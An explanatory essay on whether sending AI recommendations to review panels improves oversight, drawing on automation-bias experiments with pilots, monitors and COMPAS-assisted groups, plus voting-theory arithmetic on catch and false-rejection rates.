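# Whether Sending AI Recommendations to Groups of People Adds Oversight or Only Delay

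## What a group of reviewers is meant to add

Many organisations use AI systems to recommend decisions and require people to approve each recommendation before it takes effect. The approval may come from one person or from a review group, meaning two or more people who must consider the recommendation, whether they meet, vote or sign in turn. In a hypothetical case, a city housing office has an AI system that reads applications for emergency housing and recommends granting or refusing them. The system recommends refusing one family on the grounds that their income is too high, but it has counted a one-off insurance payout as monthly pay, as a bank statement in the file shows. The recommendation goes to a panel of three housing officers.

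Three officers give the family three chances that somebody opens the bank statement. They also take up three people's time, and each of them might reject a correct recommendation. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, by the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), bases its theory of committees on two trade-offs, one between approving bad proposals and rejecting good ones, and the other between better screening and the resources it takes. The paper is about investment projects, but the same trade-offs apply to AI recommendations that need approval.

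### Four ways to arrange the group

Each officer can read the file alone, write down a judgement and then vote. The office has to decide how many rejections stop a recommendation, and that choice matters a good deal.

Instead of voting silently, the reviewers can meet and talk until nobody objects. The officer who noticed the payout can then tell the other two about it, though a confident colleague can also talk that officer out of objecting.

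Bureaucracies usually have people sign off in sequence. A caseworker approves, then a team leader, then the head of the office, and any of them can stop the file. Sah and Stiglitz call this a hierarchy. It accepts the same files as a committee that must be unanimous, provided that people judge the same way in both. It uses fewer working hours, because a file that the caseworker rejects never reaches the team leader. But files take longer to approve because the signers work one after another, and each later signer knows that someone has already approved.

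The last arrangement is arbitration, in which two officers judge the case separately. If they disagree, or if local rules call for another decision, a third person decides.

Any of these can include independent review, in which each person judges the case before seeing the others' conclusions. In the strict form, each person also judges it before seeing the AI's answer. A secret vote is not independent review if the reviewers have already discussed the case.

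### The four results of a review

Two rates describe how well a group reviews recommendations. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject or correct. The false rejection rate is the share of correct recommendations that they reject.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI, describes the same failures in terms of reliance. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, so its rate is one minus the catch rate. Under-reliance means departing from the AI when it is right, so its rate is the false rejection rate.

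Organisations can more easily count the override rate, the share of all recommendations that reviewers reject, but by itself it is weak evidence of whether reviewers catch errors. Suppose the housing system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A panel that rejects 50 has an override rate of 5%, whether it found every error or none of them. Rubber-stamping, meaning approval that reviewers would have given whether or not the recommendation was correct, usually produces a low override rate, but so does careful review of a very accurate system. To tell the two apart, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong.

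### Why one reviewer misses errors

Experiments suggest that a single reviewer misses enough errors for a group to have something to add. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what it does not flag, without checking other available evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) separates errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. The officer who signs the family's refusal without opening the bank statement makes an error of commission, while an officer who overlooks a forged lease because the software did not highlight it makes an error of omission.

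Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. A list told them which of the student's five answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest read that an AI grader had. Each teacher then entered a mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

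When the 5 was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Their marks were on average 1.59 points from the fair mark, against 1.39 points for those who thought a colleague had given it. After adjustment for the teachers' subjects, counties and backgrounds, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague group's gap from the fair mark. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. Megalokonomou suggests an explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The teachers' ratings of the grader's ability fit that explanation, but the researchers collected them after the marking and treat them as only suggestive.

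Teachers also deferred to the harsh mark when they believed a colleague had given it. It was three points too low, and they still finished nearly a point and a half from the fair mark, even though the evidence was on the page. So most of the deference had nothing to do with AI. People defer to a mark because it is already there, and an AI label makes this somewhat worse if the mark is strict. This raises a concern about sign-off in sequence, where the second signer sees the AI's recommendation and a colleague's approval together.

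In other experiments, individual reviewers caught a fairly low share of AI errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes earlier work by Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists read mammograms and attached a deliberately wrong AI suggestion to 12 of the 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell to 19.8%, from 79.7%. For very experienced readers it fell to 45.5%, from 82.3%. Experience helped a lot, but very experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong.

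The effort required to reject a recommendation also affects how often reviewers do it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check carbon emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong let more wrong figures through than those who only had to flag them. Paying for accuracy had no consistent effect, but people sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts did. Panels often put the same burden on dissenters by requiring them to write a memo, while members who agree only have to sign.

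Studies that count changes of mind report much smaller numbers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the United States Military Academy with one from the general public and found that people switched to wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These figures do not contradict the mammography results, because they leave out everyone who would have made the same error without the AI, and that group can be large. In the trial behind *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI showed pathologists a wrong diagnosis in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologist's answer matched it in 93 of the 120. Counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate it, because the pathologists had also read the cases without the AI and had been wrong in 81 of the 93 then too. The AI's error accompanied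 a change from right to wrong in only 12.

Those 81 readings are the more worrying ones for someone designing a review group. A second pathologist is a decent remedy for a colleague's inattention, but a slide that misleads both the software and the first pathologist has a fair chance of misleading the second.

People can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Groups therefore need to catch errors without rejecting good advice, and a measure that helps with one can hurt the other.

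### Anchoring and conformity

Two further mechanisms matter more once several people review the same case.

Anchoring is the tendency of the first answer people see to influence their later judgements. Researchers often measure it with the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and the person's original estimate. Someone who says 40, hears 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of one half. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate available. In the statistical model of their final answers, the AI's estimate carried nearly as much weight as their own earlier one, and time pressure increased its influence. In about 7% of consultations,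 an expert replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one after seeing the AI's.

As Rosbach and colleagues point out, giving half the weight to well-meant, independent advice is usually sensible, and the experts did better overall with the AI than without it. But the AI gives everyone in a group the same anchor. If three people each move halfway towards the same wrong number, averaging their answers cannot remove the shared error.

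Conformity is changing or withholding one's judgement to match that of other people. In Solomon Asch's classic experiments from the 1950s, participants said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, in a room where everyone else was secretly working for the experimenter. When the others all gave the same plainly wrong answer, participants went along with it about a third of the time, while people who judged alone almost never made the mistake. Asch's participants faced strangers and had nothing at stake, so the figure should not carry over directly to a panel of professionals. But the experiments do show that people will give an answer that contradicts what they can see, and a housing officer whose two colleagues have already said "refuse" is in a similar position.

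### Three independent reviewers

Simple arithmetic shows what a group could add if none of this interfered. Suppose each housing officer catches 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly rejects 10% of its correct recommendations. The numbers are invented, although 40% is close to what the very experienced radiologists managed. Suppose too that the officers judge independently, so one officer missing an error doesn't make the next officer any more or less likely to miss it.

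If any one officer can stop a case, an error gets through only when all three miss it. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the group catches 78%. A good recommendation also gets through only if all three accept it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of the time, or 73%, so the group wrongly rejects 27% of good recommendations.

Under majority vote at least two officers must object. All three catch an error 6.4% of the time, and exactly two of them do so 28.8% of the time, which makes 35%. That is fewer than one officer working alone. In exchange, the group wrongly rejects only about 3% of correct recommendations. For the batch of 1,000 recommendations with 50 errors, the expected results are:

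| Who decides | Errors caught, of 50 | Correct recommendations rejected, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 20 | 95 |
| Three officers, any one can stop | 39 | 257 |
| Three officers, majority vote | 18 | 27 |

A theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785 explains why adding two competent people to a panel can make it worse at finding errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each voter is instead more likely to be wrong than right, a majority becomes less reliable as the group grows.

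When a recommendation is correct, each officer is right 90% of the time, so a majority is right even more often. When it is wrong, each officer is right only 40% of the time, so a majority does worse, and adding officers lowers its accuracy further. Five officers voting by majority would catch 32% of wrong recommendations, and eleven would catch 25%. The conditional version of the theorem applies here, and it requires people to be right more than half the time both when the recommendation is right and when it is wrong, not just overall.

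The majority panel lets through more ineligible refusals and mistaken grants than one officer does, even though it makes the right call on 94% of the 1,000 recommendations, compared with 87.5% for the officer. An office that tracked only the share of correct decisions would conclude that the panel was a success and miss the increase in these errors.

Arbitration has the same problem. If two officers judge separately and a third settles disagreements, the outcome is the same as a majority vote of three, because a third vote matters only when the other two split. Arbitration does save labour, since the third officer would see only about 195 of the 1,000 files. It can catch more errors than a single reviewer, but only if the arbitrator gets more than half of the disputed errors right. That seems achievable, because a disagreement is a sign that the file needs a closer look.

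Whether any one person should be able to stop a case depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Compared with majority vote, the any-one-can-stop rule catches about 22 more errors in the batch and rejects about 231 more good recommendations. Leaving reviewers' time aside, the rule is worth using if letting one error through does more harm than rejecting about eleven correct recommendations. Sah and Stiglitz derive the general condition, which implies that a group should require more approvals when bad proposals are more common or more harmful. The ratio of eleven to one may be easy for the housing office to accept if a rejected recommendation only goes back for another look while an error leaves a family homeless, but it would be much harder to accept in an emergency room.

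### Reviewers who fail together

The 78% figure depended on reviewers' judgments being independent, which they rarely are in practice, even when reviewers don't talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes votes that do not influence one another from votes that are statistically independent, and secret ballots ensure only the former. People who read the same misleading file, learned the job from the same manual or work in the same noisy room tend to make mistakes on the same cases. The lung pathology readings suggest this effect can be strong. An AI recommendation adds another shared influence, at least if everyone sees it before judging.

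A simple way to include this is to suppose that the officers think as one in some share of cases and independently in the rest. The catch rate when any one of them can stop a case is then

s·c + (1−s)·(1−(1−c)^n)

where s is the share of cases in which the reviewers think as one, c is the catch rate of a single reviewer, and n is the number of reviewers. The left-hand part covers the cases in which the group is in effect one person and catches errors at that person's rate. In the right-hand part, (1−c)^n is the chance that all n independent reviewers miss an error, so one minus that is the chance that somebody catches it.

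With s at 70%, c at 40% and three officers, the formula gives 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.784, or about 52%. The two extra officers now add 12 percentage points, down from 38 when everyone judged independently. Replacing c with the false rejection rate gives 15%, down from 27%, so the added harm shrinks in the same proportion as the added benefit. The review still takes as many hours, because three people still read the file.

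A bigger panel can't recover the loss either. Ten independent officers would catch more than 99% of errors, but ten who all make the same judgment in 70% of cases would catch 58%, and adding more officers would not raise the figure above that. To exceed 58%, the office has to lower s or raise c, for example by giving officers different evidence or having them judge before they see the AI's answer.

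The all-or-nothing assumption is crude. In a more common model from voting theory, each voter separately follows an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise ignores the leader. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that if the leader is as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two votes equals the square of that probability. In the all-or-nothing model, the correlation among wrong recommendations is s. To match a correlation of 0.7, each officer would have to follow the leader about 84% of the time. If any one officer can stop a case, three such officers would catch 51% of errors. The two models give almost the same result, so the finding does not depend on the all-or-nothing assumption.

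The true value of s for a human panel is much less clear, and 70% is only an illustration. Some of the best measurements come from panels of AI models. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Models from different families had correlations of around 0.6 in their underlying judgements, and repeated runs of the same model were close to copies of one another. People may well be more varied. But the theory in the paper does not depend on who is voting. As correlation rises, a unanimity rule lets more bad proposals through, and as it approaches one, a committee of any fixed size behaves like a single member.

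Li and Hai also point out that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that a proposal is sound than approval with a dissenter. This can occur when reviewers are more alike in their judgements of bad proposals than of good ones, as could happen if an AI's errors come with an explanation that persuades everybody.

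## Flight crews and an automated monitor

The first direct test of whether a second person reduces automation bias took place in a simulated cockpit in the 1990s. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, had already found that people working alone missed problems their automation failed to announce and followed it when it was wrong. Airliners have two pilots, but almost all of this research had tested one person at a time. NASA funded an experiment to compare individuals with two-person crews. Crews might be expected to do better because, as Skitka wrote in *Automation*, her final report to the agency, two people watching the instruments would seem to have twice the chance of noticing a fault.

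The automation was a monitoring aid, far simpler than a modern AI system. In one corner of a computer screen, it displayed messages that reported an event and recommended a response. The rest of the screen showed a moving target that participants tracked with a joystick, a map with markers along the route, and four gauges. Participants had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker or a gauge went into the red. The researchers told them that the map and gauges were always right, and that the aid was highly reliable but could make mistakes. Participants could therefore tell when the aid was wrong by checking the map and gauges.

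### People flying alone

Skitka counted errors of omission, in which people missed something when the aid gave no message, and errors of commission, in which they followed a wrong message. People also overlook things without automation, so she first had to check that the aid caused the omissions.

In one experiment, 80 students flew alone, half with an automated aid and half without. The aid gave no message for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. Both groups had the same events and gauges, so the aid had made people stop watching. The aid also gave wrong directives on six other occasions, and students who had it followed 3.92 of them on average. Nearly a quarter of those students followed all six.

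The students did this even though, on average, they underrated the aid. Its directives were right 94% of the time, and the students' average guess was about 82%. Those who guessed lower did make fewer commission errors, but the group's overall behavior suggests that publishing an AI system's error rate may not cure over-reliance.

The aid was still worth having, since students who used it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A second person might keep that gain and remove some of the new errors.

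### Adding a co-pilot

For the crew experiment, Skitka recruited 144 students: 96 worked in 48 pairs and 48 worked alone. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives. In each pair, one randomly chosen student was the pilot, who did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The other was the co-pilot, who had to help monitor the map and gauges while working through 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. The researchers told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

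The experiment also tested some simple remedies. In training, a third of the crews learned that they could check the aid's directives against the map and gauges, which was the normal instruction. Another third learned that they must check them. The remaining third learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them, and was also told to verify everything. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" next to each directive.

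On average, crews made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each. They therefore caught about 46% of the wrong directives. A second person made no significant difference to either kind of error, and neither did the "Verify" prompt or the instruction that crews must verify. Skitka and colleagues (2000) concluded in the published version, *Automation bias and errors*, that teams and people working alone were equally likely to make either kind of error.

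"Equally likely" slightly overstates what the data support. With 48 crews on each side and results this spread out, the experiment would probably have missed a true difference of half an error. But if one person misses 1.85 events out of six, two people watching independently should both miss only about 0.6, and the experiment should have detected a difference that large. So the pairs got nowhere near the full benefit of independent monitoring, though they may have got a small benefit.

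Only the training about automation bias helped, and it reduced only commission errors. Crews who had it made an average of 2.59 of these errors, compared with 3.84 after normal training and 3.31 for crews who were taught only that they must verify. The bias-trained crews were given the same instruction to verify, so the reduction seems to have come from explaining the errors. These crews still followed 43% of the wrong directives.

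The training did not change how often crews made omission errors, probably because a trained person can become suspicious of a wrong directive, but an event that the aid misses produces no message, and catching it takes constant attention to the gauges. Skitka did not report how often the bias-trained crews ignored correct directives, so the training may also have raised the false rejection rate.

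### Professional pilots

Students with a few minutes' practice are a poor substitute for airline crews. *Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier and colleagues, 2001) reports a companion study that NASA Ames ran with professional pilots, in which automation bias persisted. But every pilot in that simulation flew as part of a pair. A crew that makes errors may still make fewer than either pilot would alone, and the study couldn't test this without solo pilots under the same conditions. Skitka gave this missing comparison as the main reason for running the student experiment, which included it.

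People can agree that they should check an automated warning and still fail to do so when it appears. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flights, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. This fits the student result, in which an order to verify had very little effect.

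*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested whether accountability reduces errors among pilots of "glass cockpits", which display flight information on computer screens. The pilots flew scenarios that allowed both kinds of error, and the researchers varied how accountable they were for their performance. This imposed accountability had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check the automation against other cues, and made fewer errors.

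An organisation can't do much with that second finding. It came from an analysis after the fact, and careful pilots may simply tend both to feel accountable and to check. It also doesn't show how to make someone feel accountable. The same study gives a reason to distrust reviewers' own accounts of their checking, because pilots describing how they had reached a decision tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

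### Why the co-pilots helped so little

Skitka inferred from a written test that commission errors in the simulator came from failing to look at the gauges, rather than from seeing contrary readings and trusting the computer over them. In the test, 70 students read about an emergency in which the computer reported a fire in one engine and the gauges showed that the other was failing. They made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. They showed no overall preference for the computer and generally followed whichever source was more reliable. If Skitka's inference is right, a second person can help, but only if that person looks at the gauges.

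In two further scenarios, however, about a car and a nuclear power plant, people often favoured action when one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing, whichever source proposed it. The wrong directives in the simulator always called for action, while the gauges generally indicated that none was needed. Some of the commission errors may therefore reflect a preference for acting, which a co-pilot could easily share.

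The explanation most relevant to groups is social loafing, the tendency of people to make less effort on a shared task than they would alone. Skitka cited a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. Psychologists have also documented the opposite effect, social facilitation, in which the presence of others improves performance, so the result of adding a co-pilot was not obvious in advance.

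People may also loaf when they share work with a computer. Aviation Today suggested that they treat it as a team member and put in less effort as a result. Skitka's experiment, in which students flew alone, offers some support: those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. On this account, a pilot could already leave work to the computer before a co-pilot joined. But the students answered the questionnaire after flying, and those who had just spent an hour following the aid's recommendations might well describe it as having been in charge.

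The crew experiment cannot settle whether the co-pilots loafed, because nobody directly measured how much each person monitored. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey pointed this out in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016) and designed an experiment that measured it. Thirty-six people ran a simulated chemical plant, and one of their three tasks was to check an automated system's diagnoses by clicking to reveal two underlying readings. Half worked alone. The rest believed that a partner was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count. Dividers separated the partners, who could not talk.

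People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while those with a partner checked 85. Everyone had the same other tasks, so extra work cannot explain the difference. When the researchers counted a diagnosis as checked if either partner had checked it, the pairs reached 125, which was not significantly more than people working alone.

Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person, but their averages show a smaller loss. If both partners had kept checking independently at the solo rate, they would have covered about 137 diagnoses, so loafing removed roughly half of the possible gain. With a sample of 36, the remaining gain could be due to luck. The pairs' advantage was clear in the first two of twelve blocks but mostly disappeared afterwards, as people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners slightly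 less. The session lasted only 48 minutes. The automation never failed during it, so the experiment measured checking, not errors caught.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reported two experiments that included failures. Participants who had a partner and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer of the failures than participants working alone, and the pairs' combined performance was no better than one person's. When participants with a partner expected feedback on their own performance afterwards, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pairs did better than one person. This is the best evidence from these experiments that a second monitor can be worth having if each person expects somebody to look at their individual work, a condition that is fairly easy to meet.

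That seems to conflict with the pilots' results, since they did no better when researchers made them accountable. But those pilots flew alone, so they had no partner to leave the checking to, and accountability had no loafing of that kind to correct. Accountability may restore the effort people withdraw when they join a group but do little about each person's automation bias.

The multiplication problems are the biggest reason for caution about the original null result. Skitka called them a modest workload, but if the four flights were as long as those in her solo experiment, a co-pilot who meant to finish all 75 had about 27 seconds for each, with no time left for the gauges. In a research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention, as the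 arithmetic did for the co-pilots. In the crews, only the pilot could press the button, and in the solo experiment a gauge stayed in the red for only ten seconds. If the timing was the same for the crews, a co-pilot had those ten seconds to look up from the arithmetic, see the gauge and get the pilot to act. Nobody recorded whether co-pilots missed the gauge problems, noticed them and kept quiet, or spoke up too late.

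The experiment is therefore weak evidence about an attentive second reviewer who has the whole file and an afternoon to read it, but stronger evidence about one who has a full workload of their own, as second reviewers do in many organisations.

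## Small groups judging who will reoffend

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, and showed them a computer's prediction with each file. Some participants decided alone, and the others had to agree on an answer in a chatroom. Every member of a group had the same file, an equal say and no competing task, unlike the co-pilots, who had arithmetic to do and relied on the pilot to act on what they noticed.

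The predictions came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that several US states have used to assess defendants. It turns the answers to 137 questions into a risk score from 1 to 10. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* notes that COMPAS's developers label scores of 5 to 7 "medium". Chiang and colleagues converted every score of 5 or more into "will reoffend", so participants were sometimes told that a defendant would reoffend when the tool had given only a medium score. Participants also saw eight facts about the defendant, including age, race, past crimes and the current charge. The defendants were real people from Broward County, Florida, and the records show who reoffended.

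Participants began with eight practice cases and learned the true outcome after each one. COMPAS got five of the eight right, so they had seen it make mistakes. They then judged six more cases without feedback, for a bonus of 40 cents per correct answer. Each chatroom discussion began with an automated message stating the tool's prediction. A group could move on only when all its members had selected the same answer, so a single member who objected to the recommendation had to persuade the others to reject it.

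In the end, 93 people worked alone and 233 worked in 92 groups. The researchers had planned groups of three, but some members dropped out or went idle, which left 49 trios and 43 pairs.

### More agreement with the tool, right or wrong

| | People working alone | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the tool, all cases | 60% | 73% |
| Followed the tool when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Departed from the tool when it was right | 37% | 24% |
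| Gave the correct final answer | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Working in a group cut the catch rate from 47% to 32% and the false rejection rate from 37% to 24%. Both changes are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy is not. The data are compatible with groups being anywhere from about 4 percentage points less accurate to 9 points more accurate.

Accuracy barely changed because COMPAS was wrong nearly as often as it was right. The researchers drew the six cases from a pool of 30, and COMPAS was correct on 17 of the 30 (56.7%). In 100 such cases, groups would do better than individuals on about seven of the roughly 57 correct predictions, because they rejected good advice less often, and worse on six or seven of the 43 wrong ones, because they accepted bad advice more often.

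Discussion made people more willing to accept the tool's predictions but no better at telling good ones from bad. People working alone followed the tool 63% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, a difference of 10 percentage points. For groups, the figures were 76% and 68%, a difference of 8 points.

If these rates stayed the same with a better tool, groups would be more accurate overall than individuals whenever the tool was right more than about 54% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, groups would lead by more than 11 percentage points, though they would still let through more of its errors than individuals would. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because people would probably treat such an accurate tool differently.

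### Would a silent vote have done better?

As with the housing officers, a majority vote would have lowered the catch rate a little even without discussion, because people working alone caught slightly fewer than half of the errors. If three people each catch 47% of errors independently, the chance that at least two catch a given error is 3 × 0.47² × 0.53 + 0.47³, or about 45.5%. A majority vote would therefore follow a wrong prediction just under 55% of the time, compared with 68% for the groups in the chatroom.

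Ties could largely explain the extra 13 points, even if conversation had no effect, because 43 of the groups had only two members and a pair that disagrees has no majority. Suppose that every divided pair went with the tool. A pair would then catch an error only when both members did, which is 0.47², or 22% of the time, and would follow the wrong prediction the other 78%. Averaging over 49 trios that vote by majority and 43 pairs that behave this way, groups would follow wrong predictions 65% of the time, close to the actual rate. The same assumption also gives a false rejection rate close to the one observed.

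| | Follow the tool when it is wrong | Depart from it when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| One person, observed | 53% | 37% |
| Three independent people, majority vote | 54% | 31% |
| 49 trios by majority, 43 pairs with the tool breaking ties | 65% | 23% |
| The actual groups, observed | 68% | 24% |

The close match does not prove that pairs followed the tool when they disagreed, because the published averages combine pairs with trios. If divided pairs had tossed a coin instead, the expected figure in the first column would have been 54%. Still, the calculation suggests that groups may have caught few errors mainly because disagreements defaulted to the tool, rather than because members talked one another out of sound objections. If the same pairs had rejected the prediction whenever they disagreed, they would have followed only 28% of wrong predictions but rejected 60% of correct ones. In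 a two-person review, the rule for settling disagreements can matter more than the discussion.

The benchmark also treats every error as equally hard to spot. Suppose that everyone noticed 29% of the tool's errors, but only one person in four noticed each of the rest. The average catch rate would still be 47%, but a majority vote among three people would follow the wrong prediction about 60% of the time. With the same average, no other pattern of difficulty would produce a higher figure, and some could lower it to 47%. Uneven difficulty could therefore explain part, but not all, of a gap between 55% and 68% for trios.

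Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which online workers judged whether 1,000 Broward County defendants would reoffend, without seeing any computer prediction. A typical participant was right 62% of the time. The majority vote of 20 participants, who never spoke to one another, was right 67% of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the majority would have been right in more than 80% of cases. Participants evidently misjudged the same defendants, as one would expect when everyone reads the same few facts and some people with long records don't reoffend.

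Chance could also account for part of the gap. The 53% for people working alone has a margin of error of about 7 points, which also affects any benchmark calculated from it, and the groups' 68% has a similar margin. The evidence that groups followed wrong predictions more often than individuals did is stronger than the evidence that they did worse than a majority vote would have.

### What the groups said about the tool

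In the chat logs, groups often began their discussion with the prediction. One group's first message was "I agree with the machine prediction." Others began with a short summary that put the tool's answer next to the defendant's record, so the group started from a position that anyone who disagreed had to argue against.

Other participants formed a view from the file and cited the prediction as support. One predicted that a woman would not reoffend because she had stayed out of trouble for 42 years, and added that the machine agreed. This gives members who agree with the tool an advantage in an argument, because they can cite a second opinion as well as the file.

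Groups also used the prediction to break ties. In one group, a member leaned towards thinking that a man charged with stealing a car would reoffend, but wasn't sure. Another wrote that he would not. A third, who had seemed to accept both views, suggested, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member then offered to go along with whatever the others thought. The group could adopt the tool's prediction without anyone having to defend it, and nobody in that exchange gave a reason to believe that it was right about this defendant.

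Groups could reject the tool's answer just as quickly. In another discussion, one member began by writing that the case could go either way and that the machine predicted reoffending. A second member objected that this was only the defendant's second offence and the first had been as a juvenile. The other two agreed at once. Chiang and colleagues conjecture that groups fall back on the tool when members hold weak and conflicting views, and reject it when one member disagrees strongly. If they are right, members' readiness to go along with others lets errors through but also allows one confident person to stop them.

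These examples show how the tool could influence a group, but the researchers don't report how often groups opened with its prediction or used it to break a tie. Some groups never mentioned the tool. Anchoring may have played a part, but people working alone saw the same prediction just as early, so anchoring could explain the difference between groups and individuals only if discussion strengthened it.

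*The Cost of Collaboration* (Minson and Mueller, 2012) found that pairs gave other people's numerical estimates less weight than individuals did, because the pairs were more confident in their own. The pairs had already made an estimate, whereas the groups judging defendants saw the tool's answer before forming one. This may explain why those groups deferred more than individuals and the pairs deferred less, although the tasks and the advisers also differed. Chiang's team later changed that order and added a language model that played devil's advocate, in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024).

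### Confidence and credit

People working alone felt less confident when they went against the tool, but groups showed no similar drop. Group members who rejected a wrong prediction rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.81 for people working alone. Chiang and colleagues see this as potentially desirable, since reviewers should be confident when they are right to object.

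But the groups' objections do not seem to have been any more reliable. The published rates and the tool's overall accuracy across the pool imply that both groups and people working alone were right in about half of the cases in which they rejected its prediction. The confidence result was also only narrowly significant, and the other three comparisons were not significant. The experiment therefore gives a manager little reason to take a panel's confidence as a sign that its objection is sound.

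After learning the outcomes, participants divided the credit or blame for each decision among themselves, the tool and, in groups, their teammates. The researchers scaled the answers so that 1 meant an equal share. When the decision was correct, group members gave the tool 0.96 of an equal share, compared with 0.89 from people working alone, and took slightly less credit for themselves. The difference came mainly from cases in which the tool had been right.

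There was no significant difference in how much blame the tool received for wrong decisions. This is some evidence against the idea that groups followed the tool more because they could blame it. However, participants filled in the charts afterwards, and people may not know why they agreed with a machine.

### Black and white defendants

COMPAS is controversial largely because its errors differ by race. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that the tool misclassified Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk nearly twice as often as comparable white defendants. The imbalance was larger in the pool of 30 cases, where the tool wrongly predicted reoffending for 44.4% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 11.1% of the white ones. Since groups followed the tool more, one might have expected them to copy more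 of its bias.

By at least one measure, groups treated Black and white defendants more equally than individuals did. People working alone were right about 48.4% of Black defendants, 14 points below their accuracy for white defendants. Groups were right about 56.9% of Black defendants and 58.7% of white defendants, a gap of less than 2 points. The gap narrowed mostly because groups judged Black defendants more accurately, but also because they were nearly 4 points less accurate than individuals about white defendants.

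Other measures improved less clearly or not at all. The selected Black and white defendants had reoffended at the same rate, yet both groups and individuals predicted reoffending more often for the Black defendants, by 8 or 9 percentage points. False alarms were also more common for Black defendants, by 12 points when groups decided and 19 points when individuals did, but this difference between groups and individuals could easily be due to chance. Equal accuracy was one of three main fairness measures, and its p-value of 0.028 would rise to about 0.08 after a standard correction for testing all three. The accuracy result is encouraging, but a larger experiment would need to confirm it.

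### Groups with different outlooks

If reviewers make the same mistakes because they think alike, mixing people who think differently should help. To explore this, the researchers used participants' judgments of eight other defendants, made a few days earlier without the tool. They worked out how much each person's predictions depended on the defendant's race and on whether the charge was a felony or a lesser offence. They called a group highly diverse if even its two most similar members leaned in opposing directions.

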